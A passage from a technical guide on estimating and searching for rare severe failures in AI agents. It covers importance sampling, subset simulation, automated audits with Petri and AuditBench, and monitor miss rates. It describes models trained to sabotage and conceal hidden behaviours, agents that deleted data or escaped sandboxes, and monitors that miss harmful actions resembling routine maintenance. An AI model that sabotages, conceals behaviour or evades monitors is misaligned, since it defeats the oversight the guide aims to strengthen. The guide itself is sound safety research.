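Over many repetitions, the estimate averages out to p, as long as the unsafe model can produce every harmful answer that the target can.

Suppose only one answer is harmful. The target gives it once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe model gives it half the time, so the answer's weight is 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. In 500 answers from the unsafe model, about 250 will be harmful, and the estimate will be about 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. It will usually be within 10% of the truth. Sampling the target directly would take about 5 million answers to be as precise.

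### How poor overlap ruins the estimate

Now suppose the target can give two harmful answers. It gives answer A once in 100,000 tries and answer B nine times in 100,000, so p is still 1 in 10,000. The unsafe model gives A half the time but B only once in 100,000 tries.

In 500 answers from the unsafe model, testers will probably see A about 250 times and never see B. Their estimate will be about 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too low, yet it will look precise because all the harmful answers have the same small weight. B will appear in about one test in 200, and because its weight is 9, a single appearance raises the estimate to about 1.8%, or 180 times the true rate. The estimates are correct when averaged over many tests, but almost every individual estimate is badly wrong.

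This problem gets worse for agents because the ratio for a session is the product of the ratios at each step. If the two models' probabilities differ by a factor of 1.1 at each of 100 steps, always in the same direction, the ratio for the session is about 14,000.

### Importance sampling on real models

Angell and colleagues made their unsafe models by activation steering. They compared a model's activations on harmful and harmless examples, then added the difference to its activations while it wrote. Stronger steering produced more harmful answers but also made the unsafe model less like the target.

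Blending the unsafe model's token probabilities with the target's can improve the overlap, as can letting the target take over after the first few tokens. Blending also ensures that every answer the target could give has some chance of appearing. An automated search chose the best combination of settings using a tenth of the queries.

The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. For example, it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. It also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for invented facts. Its advantage was larger when the behaviour was rarer.

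The evidence is weaker for very low rates. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per query. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that many samples would contain one harmful answer on average. In the main comparison, they also left out queries for which direct sampling had found no harmful answers. They report some much lower probabilities, including 5 in a trillion for one query to Phi-4, which 10,000 samples are too few to check.

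They also found that an estimate for one query is a poor guide to similar queries. When another model reworded the harmful questions without trying to make them more effective, the probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. Directly sampling responses to the riskiest rewordings gave results that agreed with the estimates.

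Angell and colleagues then used the estimates for 30% of the reworded questions to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. Importance sampling can therefore provide the elicitation probabilities for extrapolation from the worst queries, without relying on a fixed harmful sentence. But the split was random, so different wordings of the same question probably ended up in both groups. Predicting the risk from entirely new questions would be harder.

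The method requires access to the model's weights and does not correct the grader's mistakes. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend the original Qwen 3 4B with a version modified to remove its refusals, and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. The logarithm of the compliance rate falls in a roughly straight line as the blend approaches the original model, so they extend that line to estimate the original's rate.

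The 30-fold saving in their title is for ranking prompts, which can be done well without accurate rate estimates. They took prompts that had never worked in 100 tries and attempted to predict which would work at least once in 100,000. Their method ranked prompts better than importance sampling did, but the comparison used the unsafe model without the kind of blending that Angell and colleagues used to improve the overlap.

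### Subset simulation

Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare event by working through a series of less rare ones. It needs a score for how severe each outcome is, rather than an unsafe model.

1. Testers draw 100 queries from a defined distribution, run them and score the results. The score that the top ten reach becomes the first threshold.
2. They make small random changes to those ten queries and keep a change only if the new query still reaches the threshold. They continue until they have 100 queries again.
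3. They set a new threshold at the score that the top ten of this group reach, and repeat the process until the severity they care about is within range.
4. They multiply the shares that passed each threshold.

The rules for making changes come from a technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo. They are meant to produce the same mix of queries that testers would get by sampling from the original distribution and discarding everything below the threshold. Without this property, the procedure would still find severe failures, but testers could not use it to estimate how common they are.

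With a 10% pass rate, five completed levels and 30 of the final 100 samples over the target threshold, the estimate is

0.1⁵ × 30/100 = 0.000003

or 3 in a million. This takes about 550 runs, because each level reuses ten queries from the one before. With direct sampling, testers would wait more than 300,000 runs on average for one such event. The estimate is rough, though. Its standard error would be about 70% even if the samples were independent, and they are not, because each query is a modified version of another. Larger groups at each level would reduce the error.

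The method also needs mild failures that lead gradually to severe ones. For the bank agent, testers might give a low score for deleting a temporary file, a higher score for deleting a test database and the highest for deleting live records and their backups. But the queries that cause careless file deletion may have little in common with those that make the agent mistake a live database for a copy. The chain could then move towards queries that cause careless deletion and miss those that cause the most severe failure.

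### RareTrap

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, published in September 2026, applies subset simulation to language models in a system called RareTrap. RareTrap needs only a model's replies, so outsiders can use it on commercial products. The researchers looked for replies that were at least 20,000 tokens long or became almost entirely repetitive. These failures waste computing power but are not catastrophic.

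RareTrap draws 200 random numbers and uses the vocabulary of a small second model, the surrogate, to turn them into a 40-token prompt. A small change to the numbers changes the prompt, which lets the chain move from one prompt to another. The resulting distribution is precise and repeatable, but its prompts do not resemble what people type.

With the same surrogate, the estimated probability of an overlong reply ranged from 0.13% to 100% across ten openly available models. The researchers also tested two commercial models at their higher reasoning settings and estimated 1.3% for GPT-5.4 after 1,900 runs and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 after 3,700. In nearly every GPT-5.4 reply that reached the limit, hidden reasoning had used up all the tokens, so the user would have seen no answer.

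The researchers warn that these figures are not failure rates for real use. Switching the surrogate changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude, because it changed the distribution of prompts. Testers can use a fixed surrogate to compare models on the same prompts, but the invented developer cannot use it to predict how many failures will occur in a year.

RareTrap's averages agreed with direct sampling in the four configurations where the researchers compared the two. The researchers claim accuracy only in the range of probabilities covered by those comparisons. Even their lowest estimate for any model was about 1 in 4,000, which a developer could measure directly with enough runs. The results therefore support the method but do not show that it works for failures as rare as 1 in 10 million.

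### Random queries, random answers or both

Estimates of rare failures are comparable only if they treat the same things as random.

**Random queries.** In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of inputs caused a disproportionate share of models' errors on school mathematics problems whose details can vary. Their method learns to sample those inputs more often, then corrects the estimate for this oversampling, as importance sampling does. For models with error rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, the standard error was about 1% of the estimate. At the lower rate, direct sampling would need about 100 million runs to be as precise. However, a program can check the answers to mathematics problems, which avoids most of the grading errors that affect safety tests.

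In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) also varied the query but had the model always choose its most probable next token. They estimated how often the model would output a particular token when given random strings of a certain type, such as Spanish words or fragments of Python code. They chose tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which they had established with about 4 billion runs. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

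Two of their methods used importance sampling, adjusting the inputs to make the token more likely. The other two estimated the probability from the model's internals without needing an input that produced the token. The better of these recorded the model's final activations on each run and split them into two parts. It then combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 runs into about 4 billion artificial ones. This works if the two parts vary independently.

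Importance sampling was more accurate than either method based on the model's internals, although all four methods were better than direct sampling. But importance sampling has to find examples of the failure, which Wu and Hilton say is sometimes impossible. For example, SHA-256 scrambles data so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output. The probability of that output is still easy to estimate by treating the function as random. A method based on internals might similarly estimate the risk from a trigger that no search can find. So far, these methods have been tested only on single-token outputs from models with at most four layers.

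**Random answers.** Angell and colleagues' main experiments hold the query fixed and vary the answer. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) does the same to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. The method cuts a story at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours unusual readability scores. It repeats this with weaker and stronger preferences for unusual scores, then combines the samples and corrects for the bias these preferences introduce. The intermediate preferences help the method move from ordinary to extreme text, and it needs no separate unsafe model.

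Jones and colleagues' aggregate risk covers variation in both queries and answers, so it is the closest of these measures to the failure rate in use. Testers can also multiply an estimate of how often a situation arises by an estimate of how often the agent fails in it. Suppose usage records show that an engineer starts a database migration with the wrong credentials in one of every 20,000 exposed sessions. If the agent deletes the live records and backups once in 10,000 runs when testers rebuild that situation, this route contributes 5 failures per billion exposed sessions. That is a twentieth of the bank entry's limit, and testers could measure both numbers directly. But the calculation covers only one route to the loss, and it depends on the rebuilt situation matching the real one.

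### Comparing the methods

None of these studies estimated a probability anywhere near as low as 1 in 10 million for a severe action by a frontier agent over a full session. The table compares what each method needs and what researchers have shown so far.

| Method | Access needed | Main assumption | Reach so far | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation from the worst queries (Jones and colleagues) | Token probabilities, or many answers per query | The top scores follow a straight line and the sample includes every dangerous kind of query | About 1,000 times as many queries as in the test | Usually too high; too low if a dangerous kind of query is missing |
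| Stratified sampling | Replies, and each group's share of real use | Testers know which groups contain the failures | Depends on how concentrated the failures are | Too low if an untested group contains failures |
| Importance sampling over answers (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights | The unsafe model often gives the same harmful answers as the target | About 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples | With poor overlap, usually too low and occasionally far too high |
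| Extrapolation from an unsafe model (Pernice and Aranguri) | Token probabilities from both models | The logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line between the models | Ranking prompts by whether they work within 100,000 tries | Too high or too low if the line bends |
| Subset simulation (RareTrap) | Replies only | Milder failures lead gradually to severe ones | Estimates down to about 1 in 4,000 | Too low if the chain misses a dangerous region |
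| Estimation from internals (Wu and Hilton) | Internal activations | Parts of the activations vary independently | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, for single tokens in tiny models | Larger than for importance sampling in the same tests |

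## Searching deliberately for severe failures

When testers can't estimate how often a failure happens, they can still check whether the model is capable of it. In a directed search, they build the situations most likely to bring out one severe failure, watch what the model does, and follow up on anything promising. Human experts do this when they red-team a model, and software can now do much of this work.

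Finding a failure this way proves that it can happen but gives almost no information about how often it would, because testers chose the situation for its danger and not for how often users bring it about. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* makes this point about automated red-teaming, which shows where and how a model fails but not how likely it is to fail. If a tester gets the bank agent to delete live records and their backups on the third attempt, the rate in real use could still be one in a million sessions or one in a trillion.

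An empty search is harder to interpret. Its value depends on the searcher's sensitivity, the probability of finding the failure if the model has it. Let π be the developer's belief before the search that the model has the failure, and s the sensitivity. If testers check every find, so that there are no false alarms, the belief after an empty search is

π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)]

Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has a severe failure. If a search with a 90% chance of detecting such a failure finds nothing, the developer's estimate should fall to 2.4%. If the search had only a 30% chance of detecting it, the estimate should fall only to about 15%.

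### How automated auditing works

Sheahan and Carroll compared their ranking of models with the ranking from a tool called Petri. Petri uses three models: the target being tested, an auditor that runs the scenario, and a judge that grades the transcript. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes the procedure.

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which is a short brief in plain language. For the bank agent, it might tell the auditor to play an engineer who wants old test databases cleared out, one of which holds live customer records despite its name.
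2. The auditor turns the brief into a scenario. It writes the target's standing instructions, sends the user's messages and invents what each tool returns. If one approach leads nowhere, it can rewind the conversation and try another.
3. The judge picks out and quotes the important moments, then scores the transcript on 36 default dimensions, such as deceiving the user. Making the judge quote first reduces the number of details it invents.
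4. Researchers read the highest-scoring transcripts and revise the seeds.

Petri's first release had 111 seeds, and Anthropic ran them on 14 models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more and used two auditors and three judges, which gave 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores for each target. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic released Petri 3.0 in May 2026 and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation tools. Anthropic wanted the tool to be independent of any AI developer. The current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 built-in seeds.

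In the Petri 2.0 results, two auditors each ran every seed only once against each target. Two runs can easily miss a failure that depends on chance. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), an agent did damage in 4 of 32 runs of one task. At that rate, two runs would both be clean 77% of the time. Even after eight clean runs of another task, the 95% confidence interval for its damage rate reached 37%.

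*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) covers fewer behaviours in more depth. It starts from a written description of one behaviour. A model works out what the behaviour involves and invents scenarios that might elicit it. An agent then acts out each scenario, playing the user and the tools, and a judge scores the result. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours, including sabotage and self-preservation, with three sets of 100 runs for each pairing of model and behaviour. Bloom now works inside Petri, where it generates both the seeds and the scoring guide and comes with over 20 ready-made behaviours (Meridian Labs, *Petri Bloom*).

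Bloom's main result is the share of runs that score at least 7 out of 10. The runs use scenarios that a model invented to provoke the behaviour, so a developer can use this share to compare two models but can't put it into the formula for residual risk. Anthropic warns that Petri's scores are also mainly meaningful in relative terms, because they depend on a largely arbitrary mix of seeds.

### Whether the judge is right

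Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean an identical order), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second at 0.75. Agreement was strongest for very low and very high scores, where it matters most if testers only want to know whether a behaviour occurred. But 40 transcripts is a small sample, and the team had refined its instructions partly in response to those two models' mistakes. Some of the larger disagreements were over highly technical transcripts, the kind that coding agents produce.

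Anthropic reports that when the same judge scored the same Petri transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. That measures only consistency, and a judge can make the same error each time. GPT-5, for example, rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did. Anthropic recommends that users read a representative sample of transcripts themselves.

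### Blind spots

Petri depends on people for scenario ideas. Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, though good at varying one that someone had supplied. An automated audit can therefore run thousands of conversations and still miss a kind of situation that nobody thought of, as happened with Anthropic's capture-the-flag exercises.

The auditor also has to simulate everything the target interacts with. It may be unable to predict how complicated software would respond, and an invented database can't reproduce behaviour that depends on real consequences. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that Petri, by default, simulates the environment differently on each run, which makes repeats of a scenario hard to compare.

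Making the scenarios more realistic can also cause targets to miss the opportunity to misbehave. Petri 2.0 added a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and Anthropic revised many seeds as well. Together these changes cut stated evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. Several targets also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that this was likely because the opportunity to misbehave now came later and among mundane material, and some targets missed it. Before counting such a run as clean, testers should check that the target noticed the opportunity.

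An add-on called Dish runs the target inside its real software, which, according to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, gives the target the same standing instructions and tools as in the product. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) tested a similar idea in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* by giving the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code. Their measure of how well audits pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, while how often targets cheated on tasks did not change significantly. Most audits still looked artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how the targets would behave in a fully convincing one.

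### Measuring sensitivity with planted failures

To measure how often a search succeeds, researchers can train a known failure into some test models, mix in clean ones, and give them all to an auditor who doesn't know which is which. The share of planted failures the auditor finds estimates the search's sensitivity. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) recommends also reporting the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean models the auditor flags. Without it, an auditor who flagged every model would appear perfect.

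An early automated auditor uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, according to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country's interests. For each behaviour, they combined two planting methods with two ways of training the model not to admit to it, which gave 56 models.

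The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model until it had written 25,000 tokens. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and any correct guess counted as a success. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

| Auditor's tools or target models | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation plus summaries from a Petri audit | 30.9% |
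| Conversation plus the best tool, in which a helper model generates many varied inputs | 58.0% |
| Easiest group of models, average over all tools | 51.3% |
| Hardest group of models, average over all tools | 22.2% |

On the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate by more than about two percentage points over ordinary conversation. If a search with 22.2% sensitivity found nothing, the developer's estimate of the probability that the model has a severe failure would fall only from 20% to 16%.

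The Petri summaries did worse partly because the auditor relied on them too heavily and explored less on its own. Petri's standard seeds also concentrated on high-stakes sabotage, and few of the planted behaviours resembled it. Petri did help with some behaviours, such as undue deference to users, which the auditor identified in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 without it. But when the model withheld information to protect animals, the auditor identified the behaviour in 37 runs with Petri and 60 without it. A developer would probably learn more by using both approaches separately than by choosing the one with the better average.

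Repeating a search doesn't reliably find a failure that the method tends to miss, either. If every run had an independent 35.5% chance of success, five runs would find the failure 89% of the time. But for one version of a model that was biased against AI regulation, ordinary conversation found the bias in only 1 run of 16, and at that rate five runs would find it 28% of the time. Two of the other tools found it in 15 runs of 16.

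These results favour the auditor because it had ten guesses and knew that there was something to find. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the study provides no false-alarm rate.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's own audit on five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had trained three to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and the other two were harmless. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs and classified all five models correctly.

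Petri's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but averaging over thousands of transcripts hid it. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Anyone searching for rare failures should do the same, since a single confirmed catastrophe barely moves an average.

Three successes out of three is encouraging, but by the reasoning behind the rule of three, the true sensitivity could be as low as 37%. Neither of the two clean models was accused, but the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 78%.

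### Why planted failures may be easier to find

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a model on a narrow set of examples. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this changes a small and fairly readable part of the model's internals, whereas a natural failure may be more diffuse. The training can also give a model knowledge about its own behaviour that it later reveals. Models trained on documents describing their behaviour were easier to audit than those trained only on demonstrations of it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) similarly found that the more often a model mentioned its planted clinical bias, the more often an auditor with ordinary access identified the bias (a correlation of 0.79).

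The sabotaging models in Treutlein and colleagues' study were especially easy to catch because nobody had trained them to hide, some produced reasoning that revealed their intentions, and they also sabotaged coding tasks that had nothing to do with Anthropic. A model that only made plausible-looking mistakes would be much harder to recognise.

Planting a failure can also make the search harder than it would be in practice. The harmless versions in that experiment misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. If the saboteurs had been compared with the released Sonnet 4.5 instead, Petri's scores alone would have exposed all three. Natural failures may also involve no concealment. Mythos 5 took severe actions in most runs once testers had built the right scenario.

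Rarity is the larger difficulty for the bank entry. Researchers have to confirm that a planted behaviour works, so they tend to plant ones that appear fairly often. The invented developer could instead plant the deletion of backups in a series of agents, each with a narrower trigger than the last, and record how narrow the trigger is when the search stops finding the behaviour. If the search finds triggers that occur in one scenario in 100 but misses those that occur in one in 10,000, the developer knows roughly which failures it can rule out when a search finds nothing.

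### Red-teaming with experts

Experts supply unfamiliar situations that automated auditors struggle to invent, and they can judge whether an answer would be dangerous in practice. For the weapon entry, the developer needs biologists to make that judgement. It also needs people experienced in long conversations with models, even if they know no biology. Some of these experts should come from outside the company, because staff who built the model are likely to share its designers' assumptions.

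Access affects what experts can find. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes a blind game in which three of four teams uncovered the hidden objective a model had been trained to have, as Sheshadri and colleagues recount. In a later game, auditors who could only converse with the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming. An expert with a few weeks has less time than the world's attackers, but the developer can partly make up for this by providing more access than attackers will have. The developer should also let experts test the model both with and without its output filter. If they see only the filtered product, a clean result could come from a safe model or from a filter that happened to stop those particular attempts.

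Reviewers may need access to documents as well as to the model. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, it received the unredacted report and an internal review of it. It also put questions to Anthropic and interviewed key employees. METR tried to mark each conclusion that depended on non-public evidence, so that readers would know what they could not check.

The developer should set the stopping rule before the work starts. The rule might require at least 400 hours in total, and at least 100 hours since anyone last found a new kind of failure. If experts stop at the first success, they may leave worse failures undiscovered. If they stop when the release date arrives, finding nothing may only show that they had too little time, as with the three days Apollo Research had for Astra.

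Experts should record unsuccessful attempts as well as successful ones, with the hours spent, the exact model version and the safeguards that were on. The time to the first success is a measure of the effort an attacker would need. A second expert should rate each failure's severity without knowing the first rating. Testers can then rerun each successful attempt perhaps 100 times to learn whether it works reliably or succeeded by chance.

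### Training on the failures

Once testers have found failures, developers usually train the model not to repeat them, a method called adversarial training. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) used it to try to make a classifier highly reliable on a simple task. A language model continued stories, and the classifier had to block any continuation in which someone was injured. Contractors searched for injuries that the classifier let through, and the team trained it on those examples. This training did not worsen its performance on ordinary stories. Contractors could still find new failures afterwards, but it took them about twice as long: 26 minutes instead of 13 with a software aid, and 44 instead of 20 without it.

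Researchers have since automated the cycle. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that train an attacking model and its target in turn, using each new attack to repair the target. It is less clear whether these repairs remove the underlying failures. *AutoRed* (2025) reports that training an 8-billion-parameter model on 2,000 prompts from an automated search made it significantly safer on a test set from the same search, and attributes this to the similar style of the prompts. A model could improve in this way by learning to recognise the style.

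AuditBench shows that a change in what a model admits is poor evidence of a change in what it does. Its models originally tended to admit to their planted behaviours when asked, which is a sign auditors rely on. Sheshadri and colleagues collected the questions that produced admissions and trained the models to answer them without revealing anything. The models then admitted far less, even in response to new questions, but still showed the planted behaviours more strongly than the untrained model did. The team intended this result and included examples of the behaviours in the same training to preserve them, so it does not show that an honest attempt to remove the behaviours would fail. Hubinger and colleagues had already found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that harmful behaviours tied to a specific trigger could persist through safety training.

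None of these studies tested a fix for a rare, severe failure in a frontier agent. A developer can run a modest test by grouping the failures it has found by type and leaving some types out of training. For example, the bank agent might train on cases with wrong credentials while testers hold back cases with misleading database names. If the agent then fails less often only on cases with wrong credentials, it has probably learned the examples and not the general lesson.

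### Why the repair set cannot measure the failure rate

Training is most likely to have improved the model on the failures it was trained on, which were not a random sample of use. Suppose 1,000 equally common situations make the agent fail every time, and a search finds 100 of them. Training fixes those 100 and 180 of the other 900. When testers rerun the 100, they see no failures, but the agent still fails in 720 situations, so 72% of the original failure rate remains.

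A useless repair can look effective by chance. Suppose the agent fails one run in eight in each of many scenarios. If testers run every scenario once and then rerun the failed ones once, about 88% of the reruns will pass, even if nobody has changed the agent.

To measure the new failure rate, testers need to take a fresh sample of real use or apply one of the estimation methods for rare failures to cases that played no part in the repair. They should also repeat the search with a different auditor, because the model may have learned to recognise the first one. In one analysis, Anthropic found that Petri's simulated users wrote "curious" 233 times as often as real people did. Once the developer uses the held-back families to choose between two repairs, those families become part of the repair set, and testers need new ones.

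## Testing whether safeguards catch rare cases

Retraining may fix only some severe failures, so the developer still relies on its safeguards to catch the rest. The bank entry in the hazard list assumes that the command monitor and the read-only backups together miss one deletion in 1,000. To check an assumption like that, testers first have to decide what each safeguard does and which measurement would show that it works.

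### What to measure

OpenAI says its layers of protection prevent harm, limit its consequences or alert staff who can intervene. These three functions can be divided slightly further into five.

| Function | Example for the bank agent | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | A permission setting denies the agent write access to live systems | Coverage: the share of sessions in which the setting is on |
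| Block | A filter rejects a deletion command before it runs | Miss rate and false-alarm rate |
| Detect | A monitor alerts staff to suspicious commands | Miss rate, false-alarm rate and delay before the alert |
| Contain | Staff or software halt the agent and cut off its access | Time to stop |
| Recover | Engineers restore the records from a backup | Coverage: the share of records the backup holds; time to restore them |

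The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless sessions that a safeguard flags. Coverage, the share of exposed sessions in which a safeguard runs, also affects how often it blocks or detects harmful actions. If a monitor misses 1% of harmful actions but runs in only 90% of exposed sessions, and harmful actions are equally common in the other 10%, its overall miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 10%, or 10.9%.

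A correct alert can still come too late to prevent harm. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they must pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI can halt further model output in its research systems within 35 seconds of a stop command. Business Today reports that when a model in training reached the live internet in September, the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

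Those times may be short enough to interrupt an attack that takes a day, but an agent can delete a database in seconds. Suppose a monitor recognises 99% of dangerous sessions, but in a fifth of those the agent finishes before anyone stops it. The monitor prevents only 0.99 × 0.8, or 79%, of the losses, so its miss rate for the risk budget is 21%, not 1%. For the bank entry, the software has to halt the agent without waiting for a person. OpenAI's September guidelines for training recommend automatic pauses as well as alerts to someone on call, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

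Testers should measure the time from the harmful action to the moment the agent stops, both during office hours and at weekends. They can also test containment by trying to break it. For example, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its research systems.

### Why the test cases must resemble the rare ones

A miss rate is an average over the harmful actions in the test, so it depends on the mix of actions tested. Suppose the command monitor misses 0.1% of harmful deletions that look like sabotage and 30% of those that look like routine maintenance. If 95% of the test cases look like sabotage, testers will measure a miss rate of about 1.6%. If 80% of the real cases look like maintenance, the miss rate in use will be about 24%.

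The real cases may well look like maintenance. In the bank's case, the agent mistakes the live database for a test copy, so its commands and explanations could both resemble an ordinary clean-up. Testers may collect too many obvious cases because these are easier to write and agree on. Two of the guardrails in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* would have looked perfect if they had been tested only on obvious cases.

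Testers can't know the true mixture of cases before release, but they can report a separate miss rate for each kind of case and use the highest one in the risk budget, or at least show how the total changes under different mixtures.

The test should also leave out actions that would have failed anyway. If a model refuses a harmful request, nothing harmful reaches the filter, and the refusal already lowers the model's failure rate. Counting it again as a success for the filter would make the residual risk look smaller than it is.

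### How many cases a test needs

The bound for clean tests also applies to safeguards, with harmful cases in place of sessions. To show a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, testers need 299 representative cases without a miss, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. If they allow one miss, they need 473 cases.

| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
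| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

These numbers are small compared with the 30 million clean sessions needed to show the failure rate in the bank entry. The main statistical advantage of testing safeguards is that testers can present harmful actions directly instead of waiting for the model to produce them. But the cases have to be independent and representative, which is much harder than making 299 of them. As with reworded prompts, 300 variants of ten scenarios may count as only ten cases, and a clean result would then rule out only miss rates above 26%.

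A developer that improves the monitor after it misses a case needs new cases to measure the improvement, because the old ones were used to fix the monitor.

### Where the cases come from

**Recorded incidents** show real behaviour in real surroundings, including details that no tester would have thought to invent. They are few and a biased selection, because someone had to notice each one for it to be recorded. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July 2026 incident with its strengthened monitoring in place, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. OpenAI strengthened the monitoring after that incident, so it already knew what kind of behaviour to look for, and the next incident may leave different traces. Even if the incident had been a random draw from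 all future ones, a single success would rule out only miss rates above 95%. A miss would have been much more informative, because it would have shown that the new monitoring could not catch even a known case.

**Planted cases** are harmful actions that testers stage or insert among ordinary sessions. Testers can make thousands of them and know the right answer for each. The cases don't cover anything the testers failed to imagine. They may also be easy to recognise for the wrong reason, for example if one language model wrote them all in the same style. Keeping whole sources of cases out of training helps with this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested misuse classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data.

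**Random audits** of unflagged sessions are the only one of these sources that samples the safeguard's misses. They work for common problems but hardly at all for rare ones. Suppose 100 of the developer's billion sessions contain a catastrophic action. If the monitor misses one of them, reviewers who read 100,000 randomly chosen unflagged sessions have a 0.01% chance of seeing it. If the monitor misses all 100, their chance of seeing at least one is still only about 1%. Reviewers can improve the odds by reading more of the sessions that the monitor scored just below the threshold for flagging, but this doesn't help them find harmful actions that it scored as ordinary. They may also fail to recognise a harmful action when they read it.

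A developer can combine the three methods. Testers can model planted cases on recorded incidents, and when an audit finds an unfamiliar kind of miss, they can plant cases of that kind too.

### A hundred true cases among a billion sessions

Suppose the monitor catches 99% of the 100 true cases and raises a false alarm in one harmless session in 10,000. Over the year it will flag

- 100 × 0.99 = 99 true cases
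- about 1,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100,000 harmless sessions

Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. As with graders, false alarms far outnumber real ones because there are 10 million harmless sessions for every harmful one. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 10 million.

If a person spends ten minutes on each alarm, the developer needs about 16,700 hours of review a year, or roughly ten full-time staff. A large company trying to prevent a catastrophe can afford that. But if the monitor automatically halts each flagged session, it will interrupt 100,000 people who had done nothing wrong, some of them in the middle of urgent work.

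Testers can measure the false-alarm rate fairly precisely before release by running the monitor over a million ordinary sessions, where they would expect about 100 false alarms. They can't measure the miss rate this way, because a million ordinary sessions would most likely contain no catastrophic actions. A developer may therefore adjust the monitor to reduce false alarms without noticing that it now misses more catastrophic actions. To guard against this, the developer can rerun the planted cases after every change to the alarm threshold.

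### Staged review

A developer can reduce the work by having a second model review the alarms and pass only the convincing ones to a person. Suppose the second model passes on 95% of true cases and 2% of false alarms, and the person recognises 90% of the true cases they receive.

| After this stage | True cases remaining | False alarms remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 99 | 100,000 |
| Second model | 94 | 2,000 |
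| Person | 85 | Depends on how many the person confirms by mistake |

The person now reviews about 2,100 alarms, which takes 350 hours instead of 16,700. But each stage can discard true cases, and together they lose 15 of the original 100. The whole process therefore misses about 15% of cases, fifteen times the rate testers would report if they tested only the monitor. A developer could do better by having the monitor halt every flagged session at once and using the later stages only to decide which sessions may resume, but this would bring back the 100,000 interruptions.

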